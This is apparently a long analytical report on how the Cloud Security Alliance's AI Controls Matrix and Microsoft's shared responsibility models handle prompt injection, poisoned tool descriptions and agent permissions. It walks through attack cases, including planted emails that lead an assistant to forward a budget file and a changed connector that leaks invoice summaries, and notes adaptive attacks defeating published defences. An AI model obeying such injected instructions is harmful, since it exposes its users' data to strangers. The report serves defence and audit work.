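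AIS-15 calls for a property of the model, but only the resistance check tests the model's behavior. A customer could therefore label everything correctly, pass all the unconditional checks, and still run an agent that follows the instructions in every planted email. The resistance check, if the auditor uses it, places the attack "within the user input", so it also tests for direct injection.

The emphasis on formatting makes sense because a customer can inspect its own templates but not the model's training. But anyone who runs an agent can observe its behaviour. The finance department could plant a request in twenty test invoices and count how often the agent acts on it. This would take an afternoon, and an auditor would learn more from the results than from the delimiters. A customer with a working agent would also find it hard to argue that a test of the agent's resistance didn't apply.

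### Whether a tool's result is input or data

The role paragraphs for AIS-09 and AIS-15 don't mention the results that tools return, such as emails and web pages, so a company has to decide where those results belong.

Injected instructions can be read as input under AIS-09. The shared points for that control apply to "all input sources", including APIs and data feeds, and a mail tool delivers its results through an API. The platform's paragraph adds data passing between services, which describes a tool's result fairly well. On this reading, someone should check an email before the model reads it, as the Model Context Protocol specification also advises.

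On the other reading, injected instructions are data. AIS-15 mentions user instructions, system instructions and data, and an email from a stranger is plainly not one of the first two. The model should then recognise the email as data and not follow any instructions in it. This is much more demanding than AIS-09's requirement, because a filter can only look for text that resembles an attack, while a model that separated data from instructions would ignore injected instructions however they were worded.

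The two readings are compatible because the same email can be input when it arrives and data once it is in the prompt, so the safest course is to filter and label it. But a company that wanted to do less could find support for that under both readings. Under AIS-09, the application provider's paragraph covers "application-specific APIs", and a vendor could argue that another company's mail connector is not specific to its application.

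Most of the examples under AIS-15 concern the distinction between the user and the system. The audit points for model providers and application providers describe message formats with system, user and assistant roles (the assistant role is for the model's replies). There is no separate role for tool results. If a developer places them under "user", a stranger's email retrieved by a tool carries the same label as the user's request, yet the developer can still show an auditor that every message has a label. The Alliance's draft supplement for agents treats indirect injection as missing from AICM, which suggests that at least some Alliance members read these controls narrowly.

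Tool descriptions fit even less well, because any of the three labels a developer could choose would be partly wrong. The model is supposed to act on a description when it chooses a tool, so the description is not quite data. But it may come from an outside company, so it should not have the authority of a system prompt either. In Invariant Labs' demonstration with the adding tool, the hidden order was in the description.

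### Where AICM names prompt injection

None of the three controls uses the term "prompt injection" in its own text, and the guidance mentions it somewhat unevenly. The audit guidance for all three AI companies lists it as something AIS-15 should protect against. The customer's implementation guidance for AIS-15 gives it as an example of a risk, but the customer's audit points for AIS-15 omit it. Under AIS-04, the customer's auditor does ask whether the customer tests for it. In the application provider's audit guidance for AIS-08, on API security, the Cloud Security Alliance lists prompt injection among "client-side attacks", next to cross-site scripting. Client-side attacks work through the user's browser, but the planted email would work with no browser open.

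The Model Security domain covers model tampering, theft of model weights and inference security, according to Virtualization Review's report of the Alliance's presentation. Prompt injection is not on that list. Only inference security could cover it, because an injected instruction neither alters the model nor steals it. Inference means running a trained model to answer a request, so controls on inference security could extend to injection. A buyer shouldn't assume from a supplier's answers on Model Security that injection is covered, and would do better to ask about AIS-15 directly.

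### Whether a company can meet AIS-15

Read strictly, AIS-15 may require something language models cannot provide. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, and vulnerable software pastes it into a query. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

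A language model has no such separation built in, because it receives everything as one stream of text. The Centre therefore warned that companies may never be able to completely prevent prompt injection, unlike SQL injection.

Suppose a developer puts markers around each email and tells the model that everything between them is data. The developer also escapes any copy of the marker inside the email, so an attacker can't close the block early. The attacker can still write a sentence asking the assistant to forward the budget file. That sentence contains no special characters, so escaping doesn't change it, and whether the model obeys depends on its training. Reserved tokens are better than typed markers because nobody can forge them, but the model still has to learn from examples what the boundary means, and its training may not cover the next attacker's wording.

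In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). Attackers' reported success rates had originally been near zero for most of these defences, but the original tests had generally used a fixed set of attacks. The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how a defence responds and adjusts. With automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One of the defences they broke was spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, much as AIS-15's data marking does.

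A stranger who sends one email has fewer chances than these researchers had, so their results are closer to a worst case. Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how success rates rise with repeated attempts. On a benchmark of strong prompt injection attacks run by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred.

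If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.953^*k*, which is about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured rate at ten is close to this, but the rate at a hundred is far lower. So the risk probably varied, with attacks almost always failing in some situations and succeeding fairly easily in others. One planted email would usually fail against the office assistant, but an attacker who sent a hundred different ones, at almost no cost, would have a much better chance.

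Both sets of results are about a year old, and developers have since released several generations of models. Current models may resist far more of these attacks. But a lower success rate would not refute the Centre's argument, which is about whether the rate can reach zero.

However, security controls rarely remove a risk entirely. A control requiring locks is achievable even though locks don't prevent every burglary. AIS-15 requires "mechanisms enabling" the model to distinguish, and a mechanism can help without being perfect. The model provider's audit seems to allow for imperfect mechanisms, since it calls for the disclosure of known limitations. The UK Centre similarly recommends making attacks less likely and then using ordinary software to limit what a model can do if it follows an injected instruction. The second step is closer to AIS-10.

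This reply is mostly right and makes AIS-15 a reasonable control, but it also makes a plain "yes" much less informative. The control contains the word "clearly" but sets no success rate, so two suppliers could both claim to meet it even if attacks on one succeed fifty times as often as attacks on the other. The acceptable rate also depends on the agent. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable in a program that only summarises newsletters, but not in one that can change a supplier's bank details.

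A buyer could ask a supplier which model it tested, where the tester planted the instructions, how many attempts the tester had and how many succeeded. The supplier should be able to get some of this from its model provider, whose auditor already looks for published evaluation results on how well the model maintains the boundary. The rest depends on the supplier's own prompts and tools, so only a test of the finished agent can provide it.

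## Tools, plugins and agent permissions in the AI Controls Matrix

If an injected instruction gets past the checks on text, the damage depends on which tools the agent can call and what those tools can reach. To limit that damage, AICM requires companies to isolate tools (AIS-13) and set boundaries for agents (AIS-11). Its supply chain domain covers where the parts of a service come from. These controls do a fair amount to contain a bad tool but less to help anyone detect one.

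### AIS-13: isolating tools

AIS-13 requires companies to "execute AI tools and plugins in isolated environments", or sandboxes. The sandboxes are meant to keep tools away from critical systems and data, and to limit lateral movement, in which an attacker who has taken over one program uses it to reach others.

Suppose the office assistant has a tool that converts documents, and a malicious file lets an attacker take control of the converter. On an ordinary server, the attacker could search for passwords and other people's files. Inside a strict sandbox, the converter can read only the file it is converting, has no network connection and shuts down after a minute, so the attacker gets one document and can't send it anywhere.

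The Cloud Security Alliance's shared guidance on "tools and plugins used by agents" suggests isolating them in containers or virtual machines, dividing networks, and running tests in which someone tries to break out. But the examples for each role are mostly of other kinds of tool. For model providers, they are data preprocessing tools and training plugins, which people use while building a model, and for the platform, they are data-centre tools. *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* lists analytics plugins and update tools. The shared guidance would cover an email connector, but none of these paragraphs describes one.

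Auditors get a better description of an agent's tools. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors of model providers to examine how the provider validates the inputs to each tool call and whether it watches for unusual patterns of calls. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* covers customers' own code, connectors to models and business systems, and the environments in which agents run. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* covers plugins in the most detail, including how the provider approves them, limits their permissions and switches off a compromised one. The exception is *Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, where AIS-13 is about separating customers who share the same AI chips, storage and networks.

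A company can isolate only the programs it runs itself, and many of an agent's tools run elsewhere. In Microsoft's invoice example, the bank-detail service runs on the outside company's machines, so neither Microsoft nor the finance department can put it in a container. They can only restrict what the agent sends to it.

Isolation can also fail to stop an attack by a local tool. In Invariant Labs' demonstration with the stolen login keys, a sandbox would have stopped the addition tool from reading the keys itself, but the agent read them with its own access and passed them to the tool. A sandbox that blocked the tool's outgoing traffic would still have prevented it from sending the keys out.

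It would not have helped in the other demonstration, where the adding tool's description changed how the agent used a trusted email tool. The programs did not interact. The influence came only through the text that the model read, and containers do not separate parts of that text.

### AIS-11: boundaries for agents

The full text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents." It doesn't define a boundary or specify who should set it, so readers must rely almost entirely on the guidance for those details.

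Under the shared guidance, each company, including the customer, should define a boundary for each agent based on its role, the sensitivity of the data, and whether it is in testing or live use. The company should record the boundary and who owns each control, try to break through the boundary, and review it regularly. The Cloud Security Alliance also suggests decoys where appropriate. These suit agents fairly well because an office assistant asked to summarise the morning's messages, for example, has no reason to open a fake budget file on the shared drive, so an attempt to open it is a good sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

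The individual guidance for model, platform and application providers is one sentence each.

- **Model providers** should isolate their training environments, restrict outbound traffic and require signed files, to stop anyone tampering with the model's weights.
- **Orchestrated service providers** should enforce policies that block workloads outside the rules, and log violations.
- **Application providers** should put prompt filters and rate limits in the interface, and hold AI components to the same boundaries as their other back-end services.

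The model provider's sentence covers protecting a model from people and would not restrict an agent. The platform's sentence could cover an agent, but its example is an admission controller, a Kubernetes component that decides whether a program may start. An agent that is already running would not trigger it by sending the wrong file. For the customer, the Cloud Security Alliance only repeats the shared points.

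The audits are far more specific.

| Role | What an auditor looks for under AIS-11 |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Refusals and other guardrails, published limits on use in agents, and logs of agent-like use |
| Orchestrated service provider | A map of each agent's permitted APIs, access tokens for each agent, limits on the rate of tool calls, and a way to freeze an agent |
| Application provider | A list of each agent's roles, APIs and permitted actions, and logs of unapproved tool calls |
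| AI customer | A policy on using agents, staff training, risk assessments before approval, and monitoring of use |
| Cloud service provider | Hosting templates with narrow permissions, gateways that enforce each agent's permissions, and vetting of outside agents in its marketplace |

The platform's audit comes closest to describing a secure agent. An access token is a credential that a program presents when it calls another system. If the finance agent has its own token, limited to the supplier database, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't read the payroll, even if another agent on the same platform can. The Cloud Security Alliance also has the auditor check for rules on chaining, in which one agent calls another. Without such rules, the hijacked agent could get payroll data through the payroll agent. The auditor simulates a misbehaving agent to confirm that the platform can stop it,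 which tests more than reviewing a written policy would.

The application provider's list of agents, APIs and actions is simpler but probably just as valuable, because an auditor can compare it with the logs and spot calls to tools that aren't listed. For actions in sensitive areas, the Cloud Security Alliance also asks the auditor to consider whether the user can override the agent or confirm each step.

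These limits reduce what a hijacked agent can do, but an attacker can still work within them. The attack in Microsoft's invoice example used only approved tools, so the logs would have looked normal. A rate limit would stop an agent that sends a thousand messages, but this agent sent the invoice summary in one. The department might have stopped the attack by restricting the bank-detail check to a supplier's name and account number, which would have left the agent no field for the summary. It would have to enforce this with its own approved list of fields, because the outside company writes the tool's list of inputs and could add a "notes" field at any time.

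### Who grants the permissions

A platform can only enforce limits that someone has set. The customer's administrators usually grant an agent its credentials, but none of the customer's five audit checks under AIS-11 examines what they granted. The checks cover the policy on agents, training, approval, monitoring and suppliers' documentation. A finance department whose agent has full access to the company's email could pass all five if the agent's approval paperwork was in order.

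Under AIS-11, the customer's implementation guidance includes a boundary for each agent based on role and need to know, but the audit has no check for one. The reverse happens under AIS-09, where the customer's auditor looks for more than the implementation guidance suggests.

An auditor could raise the matter under other controls. Under AIS-02, on baseline application security, the customer's auditor determines whether access policies enforce least privilege, meaning that each account has only the access it needs, and whether someone reviews that access periodically. Under STA-07, the auditor tests whether the customer configures user access correctly and manages its API keys securely. AICM also has a separate domain for identity and access management. These rules should apply to an agent's account as they do to any other, but an auditor who associates access only with employees could overlook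 it.

The cloud provider's auditor checks that the provider's gateways can enforce different permissions for each agent, filter unauthorised calls and keep logs. The provider passes if it offers these features, even if no customer turns them on. Agent permissions are therefore a "dependent" shared control, in which the customer chooses the limits and the platform or the cloud provider enforces them.

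### Supply chain controls and tools

AICM's supply chain controls deal with suppliers as companies. STA-08 requires an inventory of all supply chain relationships. STA-09 requires "a process for establishing a Bill of Material for the service supply chain", which is a list of the parts in a service. The company must update this list at least annually or upon significant changes. Bregkou counts STA-09 among seven AI-specific protections that AICM has and AIUC-1 lacks.

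Such a list is most useful after something goes wrong. If a popular connector turns out to be malicious, a company with a good list can take just minutes to find every agent that uses it. Under STA-09, the Cloud Security Alliance asks the customer's auditor to check that providers' lists include APIs, versions, dependencies and risk ratings, and that customers hear promptly about the effects of changes. The examples don't include tools or plugins, although a tool that an agent calls over the internet would reasonably count as an API.

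For the finance agent, it is unclear whose list should contain the bank-detail service. Under STA-09, the customer is responsible for making sure that its providers keep lists. But the department connected this tool itself, so Microsoft has no particular reason to list it as part of Copilot Studio, and the department would need its own list.

The list might not reveal a changed tool either, because such lists generally identify parts by name and version. The malicious update in Microsoft's example kept the tool's name, and an outside company can change the text its server sends without changing the version number. A list that also included a fingerprint of each tool's description would expose the change at the next comparison. The audit text doesn't prohibit recording fingerprints, but it doesn't suggest doing so.

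Contracts can help with this. STA-11 requires service agreements to cover change management, incident communication and a right to audit, among other things. The department could use the change management clause to require notice before the outside company changes a description. That would help against careless changes, which are probably more common than malicious ones, but not against a rogue developer at the supplier, who would not give notice. Many connectors are free downloads with no negotiated contract.

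Most of the checks in this domain are also slow. Customers review agreements at least once a year under STA-12 and have a recurring process for auditing suppliers, including their "update handling", under STA-13. But a tool's description can change between two questions from the same analyst.

### How the controls cover the three failures of tool integrity

The text of these controls does not require anyone to check a tool's description, detect a change to the tool after approval, or treat its output as untrusted. The auditing guidelines come closer to requiring this, but they carry less weight than the controls because the Alliance describes them as "procedures and considerations" for auditors. A company preparing for an audit would still be unwise to ignore them.

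| Failure | Closest audit check | Whose audit | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest description | Plugin approval and security analysis (AIS-13), vetting before deployment (AIS-07) | Application provider, AI customer | Hidden instructions, if the reviewer looks only at code |
| Change after approval | Code signing, update validation and runtime integrity checks (AIS-13) | Application provider, AI customer | Changes on the supplier's own server |
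| Poisoned output | Output sanitisation for extensions (AIS-13) | Model provider | Instructions in plain language, and tools that other companies run |

The Cloud Security Alliance warns that "vulnerable third-party extensions can bypass controls." Under AIS-07, the auditor verifies that plugins and AI tools go through internal security vetting before deployment, a check that appears only in the customer's row of the guidance. Under AIS-06, the auditor also confirms that the customer's deployment policy covers "no-code integrations" and internal bots, which would include an agent that the finance department built in Copilot Studio without writing code.

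Vetting may miss a dishonest description if the reviewer checks only the code. AIS-13's audit text has seven items on managing plugins, including static analysis (examining code without running it) and dynamic analysis (examining it as it runs). Invariant Labs' adding tool could look harmless in both, because the attack was in the description. A reviewer who read the full description would have found the attack quickly. But the description is not one of the seven items, and a reviewer who didn't know that the model uses it as guidance might treat it as ordinary documentation.

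AICM is strongest on changes made to a tool after approval. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Before running the program, the platform checks the signature to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered the program since. "Runtime verification of plugin integrity" extends this check to a program already in use. For a tool that the company runs itself, these checks would catch tampering by an outsider, and requiring fresh approval for each update could also catch a bad update from the supplier.

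Signatures and integrity checks would not have stopped the attack in Microsoft's example, because the developer worked for the supplier and could presumably have signed the update with the supplier's real key. The code was also on the supplier's server, where the department couldn't inspect it. A company could still satisfy the item on "update validation" by pinning the tool's description, as Invariant Labs recommends. A good auditor would accept that, but might also accept a process that covers only software packages.

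Another of the seven items, behavioural monitoring of plugins in production, may be the most promising for remote tools. A call to a bank-detail checker normally contains a name and an account number. If a call contains a page of text instead, software that records the size of each call could raise an alarm without analysing the text or having access to the supplier's code. An attacker who knew about the alarm could send less data at a time, but this would slow the theft.

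The strongest wording on poisoned output is in the model provider's audit, which includes "output sanitization for all extensions to model functionality". This comes close to treating every tool's result as untrusted. But sanitising usually means removing dangerous code or characters, and the planted email contains neither. The check also best suits a model provider that runs its own tools, such as a code interpreter. In the finance agent, the results pass through Microsoft's loop, so the same wording would be more useful in the platform's audit. There, the Cloud Security Alliance includes validation of input "at integration boundaries", which could cover a tool's result, but it names only responses from model providers.

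A related item for application providers and customers, "output validation before release from sandbox", appears in a list of ways to stop a program escaping its sandbox. An engineer who followed it would probably check a tool's output for hostile code but not for instructions in ordinary language, such as a request to forward the budget file.

### A customer audited as an application provider

The customer's audit text for AIS-13 is almost the same as the application provider's. Its stated focus is that "the AI Application Provider has implemented effective sandboxing techniques". The auditor interviews software engineers, inspects container settings and looks for guidance written for plugin developers. A law firm that subscribes to a finished assistant would have no such engineers, settings or guidance.

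The implementation guidance for the same control is much less demanding. The Cloud Security Alliance asks the customer to evaluate its providers' sandboxing through audits or document requests, and to assess the risks of poor isolation before adopting a product. The simplest explanation for the difference is that someone copied the application provider's audit text into the customer's page and left the opening unchanged. The audit text could instead describe what the customer's auditor should verify about the supplier, but a customer's auditor rarely has the right to interview a supplier's engineers.

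It may not be entirely a slip, because the customer's page blurs the two roles elsewhere too. Under AIS-14, on protecting stored copies of data, the page focuses on customers' "end-user applications", which are what an application provider builds. Under STA-06, the Cloud Security Alliance expands AIC, which normally stands for AI customer, as "Application Integrator/Customer". An integrator assembles a system from other companies' parts, which describes the finance department better than "AI customer" does. AICM might have been clearer if it had made integrators a separate role.

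Even the finance department can answer only part of the AIS-13 audit. The department chose the three tools, so it can show how it approved them, what permissions it gave them and how it would disconnect one. Microsoft runs the platform and would have to supply the evidence on containers, memory limits and escape tests. Only the bank-detail company can show how it secures its own server. An auditor who gave the whole list to the department would get good answers to perhaps a third of it and suppliers' marketing material for the rest.

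### Where a tool supplier belongs

AICM's guidance mentions plugin developers but has no guidelines for them to follow. The application provider's auditor checks the plugin inventory against "plugin developer registration records" and partnership agreements, and looks for the security tests that the provider requires of plugin developers. The model provider's auditor looks at the security requirements that the model provider imposes on them. Under STA-03, the Cloud Security Alliance's list of parties that a vendor's responsibility matrix should cover includes cloud providers, orchestration layers, model developers and internal teams, but not tool developers.

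AICM defines application providers by their work building end-user applications on top of models. The bank-detail service doesn't fit that definition, because it needs no model and has no end users of its own, only other software that calls it. The company could have sold the same service to makers of accounting programs before anyone connected an agent to it. A tool supplier could still call itself an application provider, since it offers a product and runs its own infrastructure, and AICM makes application providers responsible for both. Much of AICM's guidance for application providers, on reviewing code and securing APIs, is good advice for anyone who writes a connector. A company like Figma, which offers an MCP server alongside its own product, may already be an application provider because of the AI features it sells.

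The other candidate is the orchestrated service provider, since connectors help to integrate models into businesses. This role fits a firm such as Manufact quite well, since it hosts MCP servers and has to isolate its customers from one another. The role is a poor fit for the supplier of a single tool, because an orchestrated service provider also governs models, and a tool supplier often doesn't know which model is calling its tool.

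A tool supplier seems to fit none of the five roles. The four kinds of provider supply a model or something that a model runs on or inside, and the customer uses the result. A tool supplier, by contrast, provides something that the model uses. Its most important duties are therefore to describe the tool honestly, announce changes, and take care over what the tool returns. The guidance for the existing roles covers the first two duties only from the buyer's side.

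A matrix may not need a role for every supplier. Companies have long bought services from payroll firms and couriers without giving them a column, and STA-14 requires policies that bind "all service providers throughout the supply chain" to security requirements. This approach is reasonable for the bank-detail company, which sells to businesses and expects to sign contracts. It is much weaker for a free connector that a developer published over a weekend, because there may be nobody to sign a contract. Even a supplier that wanted to cooperate couldn't learn from AICM what to promise.

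Two people might sell a single connector that lets agents read and change entries in a scheduling program, and a large customer might ask them to complete the AI-CAIQ. If they answer as an application provider, they have to explain how they sandbox plugins, although their whole product is a plugin. If they answer as an orchestrated service provider, an auditor might want to see them freeze a misbehaving agent, but they don't have any agents. They could truthfully say that most of the questions don't apply to them, but the customer would learn very little. If they decide that they have no role, they can skip the AI-CAIQ, but then every customer writes its own questionnaire.

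They would probably do better to start with what their customers' auditors will look for under AIS-13. They could sign each release, number the versions, request only the permissions the connector needs, and give customers a quick way to revoke them. Two people could manage this, and it would give a customer much of the evidence it needs to approve the connector. They should also warn customers before changing the tool's description. AIS-13's list of plugin checks doesn't include this, so they would have to think of it themselves or wait for a customer to ask.

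## Microsoft's shared responsibility models for AI and for AI agents

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model has two parties, Microsoft and the customer, while AICM has five roles. It sorts the work into three layers and divides responsibility according to what the customer buys, as cloud companies have long done for ordinary services. This makes it much easier to use than AICM. But an agent often includes parts from companies that are neither Microsoft nor the customer, and the diagram has no category for them.

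### Three layers and three ways of buying

Microsoft calls the layers AI platform, AI application and AI usage. The platform is the model and the machines, training data and settings behind it. The application is the software people use to reach the model. It may be a plain chat window, or it may add stored conversations, search results, plugins (meaning tools) and links to other business systems. Usage covers how an organisation's staff work with the application, who can access it and what data they give it.

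Most of an agent falls within the application layer, including the system prompt, orchestration loop, retrieved data, tools and memory. The model belongs to the platform layer, and credentials belong to the usage layer.

A customer can buy AI by renting machines to run its own model (IaaS), building an application on Azure's AI platform (PaaS), or subscribing to a finished product such as Copilot (SaaS). Microsoft's e-book *AI security and Zero Trust* and its compliance page *Artificial Intelligence overview* together describe roughly the following division of responsibility between Microsoft and the customer.

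| Layer | Own model on rented machines | Azure's AI platform | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI platform:** model safety, design, tuning, training data | Customer, on Microsoft's infrastructure | Microsoft runs and secures the platform; both share design and tuning | Microsoft |
| **AI application:** plugins, design, infrastructure, safety systems | Customer | Customer, with some controls built in by Microsoft | Microsoft |
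| **AI usage:** staff training, access, data governance | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer is responsible for the bottom row whatever it buys. Even a law firm that only subscribes to Copilot has to train its staff, manage their accounts and devices, set usage policies and review the product's output.

Microsoft is less consistent about the middle column, PaaS. In the overview, it shares responsibility for model design and tuning with PaaS customers, but further down it gives them ownership of "the design and implementation of AI models and applications". A company that picks a ready-made model from Azure's catalogue hasn't designed it, so the second statement isn't literally true of that company. The wording probably suits customers who bring their own model, but Microsoft applies it to everyone who builds an application.

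It is also unclear which column Copilot Studio belongs in, and this affects the finance department's invoice agent. *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents*, a post by Sakhnov, one of Microsoft's deputy security chiefs, places agents made with low-code tools like Copilot Studio under SaaS. On that reading, Microsoft would be responsible for the agent's plugins and safety systems. But although Copilot Studio is a finished product, the department wrote the agent's instructions and chose its three tools, which is the kind of work the table gives to a PaaS customer.

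### Responsibility by task, and the advice to buy finished products

The table follows Microsoft's rule that security responsibilities "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks", though a provider may offer some controls as settings for the customer to configure. Microsoft secures Copilot's servers because it runs them, and the law firm manages access because it decides who gets an account.

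The rule works well for tasks that someone already performs, but it is less useful for tasks that everyone has overlooked. If nobody compares the bank-detail service's current description with the one that the finance department approved, the rule assigns that task to no one. After a theft, Microsoft could correctly say that the department connected the tool, and the department could correctly say that Microsoft's loop fetched the new description and passed it to the model.

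Configurable controls cause a similar problem. Microsoft builds the feature, and the customer decides whether to turn it on. If the customer never does, the rule implies that the customer failed to do its part. That seems fair when the setting is prominent, but less fair when the product works normally without it and nobody at the customer has heard of the setting.

Microsoft recommends that companies buy finished AI products (SaaS) for their first use of AI and for every later one, moving to PaaS only if those products don't meet a specific need. It says SaaS minimises what the customer has to design, operate and secure. It thinks only organisations with deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics should build their own models.

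This advice is sound for the law firm, which has no engineers, even though Microsoft sells Copilot and so has an interest in the advice. The firm must rely on Microsoft to repair any filter that fails. The advice is also harder to follow than it looks, because a customer that starts with a finished product can add connectors and agents of its own. The customer then gradually takes on the work of a PaaS customer, perhaps without signing a new contract.

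### Injected instructions and the two safety systems

Microsoft's shared responsibility model puts a safety system in each of the two technical layers, the platform and the application. The platform's system filters harmful instructions sent to the AI model and harmful content it returns. Microsoft names hate and jailbreaks among the categories filtered, and says it has built such systems into its PaaS and SaaS offerings. The application's system does a "deep inspection" of the prompt's content and also inspects the application's exchanges with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications.

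The office assistant's planted email passes through both. The platform's filter receives the email as part of a long block of text, and may not be able to identify which part a stranger wrote. The planted request isn't hateful, and "forward the budget file" is an ordinary request for an office assistant. The application has more context: the text came from the inbox, the sender is outside the company, and the user asked only for a summary.

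Microsoft assigns the inspection of plugin and connector traffic to a specific layer, so anyone who knows how the customer bought the service can look up who is responsible for that inspection. The Cloud Security Alliance is less clear, leaving each company to decide how to classify the results that tools return.

| What the customer buys | Platform's safety system | Application's safety system |
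|---|---|---|
| Rented machines for its own model | Customer | Customer |
| Azure's AI platform | Microsoft | Customer |
| A finished product | Microsoft | Microsoft |

A customer that builds on Azure is therefore responsible for the check that is better placed to stop the planted email. Microsoft suggests its own Azure AI Content Safety service as one way to provide that check, but a customer that buys the service must still install it in the right place and test whether it works.

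Microsoft's presentation of the risks supports the same conclusion. *Secure and Govern AI and Agents with Microsoft Agent 365* (Ke and Jahnke, 2026), a set of slides from a June conference, places direct and indirect prompt injection, misused tools, poisoned memory and insecure MCP servers in a layer called "AI agents & applications". It lists only two dangers in the platform layer, poisoned training data and model theft. The slides also include the responsibility diagram, still with its original three layers. A PaaS customer who compared the diagram with the list of risks would conclude that nearly every danger specific to agents is the customer's responsibility.

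That goes a little too far, because how often a model follows a planted command depends partly on its training, which an application developer can't change. The responsibility diagram still lists "model safety" among the platform's tasks, so resistance to injection is arguably partly Microsoft's job under PaaS. The diagram doesn't specify how much resistance the customer can expect before its own safety system has to take over.

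### Plugins from a third party

Plugins sit in the application layer, so responsibility for them depends on which type of service the customer buys. In the overview, Microsoft takes on "plugin governance" for finished products and holds IaaS and PaaS customers accountable for "AI plugin configurations". Neither phrase clearly covers tool integrity. Configuring a plugin means choosing its settings and permissions, which a company can do correctly even if the plugin misrepresents what it does. Governance is broader and might include vetting, but Microsoft doesn't define the term in the overview.

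The diagram has no column for the company behind the bank-detail service. Ke and Jahnke's version labels the two parties "service provider" and "organization", but each diagram has only one service provider, even though the bank-detail company also provides a service. The finance department could draw a second diagram for its dealings with that company, but most of it would be blank because the company supplies no model and no AI application.

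Microsoft's product documentation is blunter about who vouches for a third party's tool. Foundry, which Sakhnov gives as an example of PaaS, is Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents. *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, a page for Foundry users, warns that third parties create the remote servers and that "Microsoft doesn't test or verify these servers." Microsoft also disclaims all responsibility for the customer's use of them. The customer therefore has to vouch for the tool or connect it without anyone having done so.

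Microsoft's position is defensible, because it can't test every server on the internet and a supplier could change a tool the day after it passed. But the customer is usually no better equipped. Neither of them can see the code on the bank-detail company's machines. The company can, but it is the only party to which the diagram assigns no responsibility.

The page does give customers some precautions:

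- keep a record of the servers they add, and prefer those that a trusted provider hosts itself to those that go through an intermediary
- allow only named tools from each server
- require a person's approval for high-risk calls, and look at the tool's name and its inputs before approving
- log the approvals, the calls and the data they share with the server

A list of allowed tool names would not have stopped the invoice attack, because the changed tool kept its name. Requiring approval for the call would have been more likely to stop it, because the stolen invoice summary was in the call's inputs, where an analyst could have seen it. But a bank-detail check hardly looks high-risk, so the department might not have required approval for it.

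The approval screen also has to show the call's inputs. Among the sample programs on the page, which developers can copy, the Python one prints the inputs before asking for approval, but the C# and TypeScript ones print only the names of the server and the tool. An analyst using a screen modelled on either of those would have approved the theft without seeing the invoices. In comments in two of the samples, Microsoft does tell developers to design their own approval process for real use.

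Foundry's disclaimer doesn't cover Copilot Studio, where the finance department built its agent. If Copilot Studio counts as SaaS, "plugin governance" would be Microsoft's job. But according to Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization*, customers control which connectors Copilot Studio agents may use by setting data loss prevention policies. Customers of Agent 365, a Microsoft product for managing agents, can also allow or block individual tools and MCP servers. Microsoft tells organisations to connect only to trusted servers that meet the organisation's own security standards, which assumes that they have such standards and can check servers against them.

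### Where an outside model provider appears

In the overview, Microsoft notes that OpenAI supplies the models in Microsoft 365 Copilot and describes how OpenAI handles personal data in training, but it does not assign OpenAI any responsibilities. Microsoft takes responsibility for "model lifecycle management" in finished products, so for the customer, OpenAI's work is part of Microsoft's.

This is convenient for the law firm, which has no contract with OpenAI and can take its complaints to Microsoft, but it makes it harder to find out how well the model resists injection. AICM has a role for the company that trains the model, and auditors who use it look for that company's published test results. A Copilot customer would have to ask Microsoft, which would have to ask OpenAI or run the tests itself.

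When customers build their own agents, the model provider may fall on the customer's side of the diagram. Agent Framework, Microsoft's software kit for building agents, works with AI services that the developer chooses, and Microsoft describes the service as "an external endpoint that Agent Framework does not control". The overview also assigns model selection to the PaaS customer. The same OpenAI model could therefore count as part of Microsoft's share in Copilot but as the customer's choice in an agent the customer builds, although OpenAI does the same work in both cases.

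### The agent model and Microsoft's advice on agents

Microsoft has a separate "AI agent shared responsibility model", which its best-practices page for AI on Azure links to as a companion document. According to the page, the model explains how Microsoft and the customer divide security responsibilities for autonomous agents. The existence of a second model suggests that Microsoft found the three layers too coarse for agents. SecurityBrief US reports that a revised internal Microsoft standard also puts more emphasis on agent identities, tool permissions and monitoring what AI systems do.

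Microsoft's 2026 advice to people who build and run agents gives specific guidance on tools, identity, memory and autonomy, and assigns most of the work to the customer, though it is not a responsibility matrix. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* describes four layers of protection: the model, a safety system that monitors it as it runs, the application, and "positioning", or how the product is explained to users. Microsoft considers the application layer decisive because it is "the only layer builders fully control". Two companies that start with the same model and tools can end up with very different levels of security.

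"Fully" is too strong for an agent with outside tools. The finance department decides whether to connect the bank-detail service and which fields to send it, but it doesn't control what the service does with them.

**Tools.** In a July post on permissions, Microsoft (2026) recommends "safe tool binding", in which the agent can use only the tools on a list fixed in advance and needs explicit permission for high-impact actions. It warns against relying on a prompt, or on a belief that the agent will only do one thing, instead of a hard limit. The post also notes that an agent's connections, say to a mailbox and a code repository, can each seem harmless but together let the agent combine information in a way that nobody approved. A customer who reviews one connector at a time would miss this risk, which is close to Willison's point about the three capabilities that make data theft possible.

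Microsoft recommends that every tool and service an agent calls check the agent's role and permissions on each call, instead of trusting that the orchestration loop has already done so. The finance department can add this check to its own supplier database, but only the outside company can add it to the bank-detail service. Microsoft's two-party division does not include that company or oblige it to add the check.

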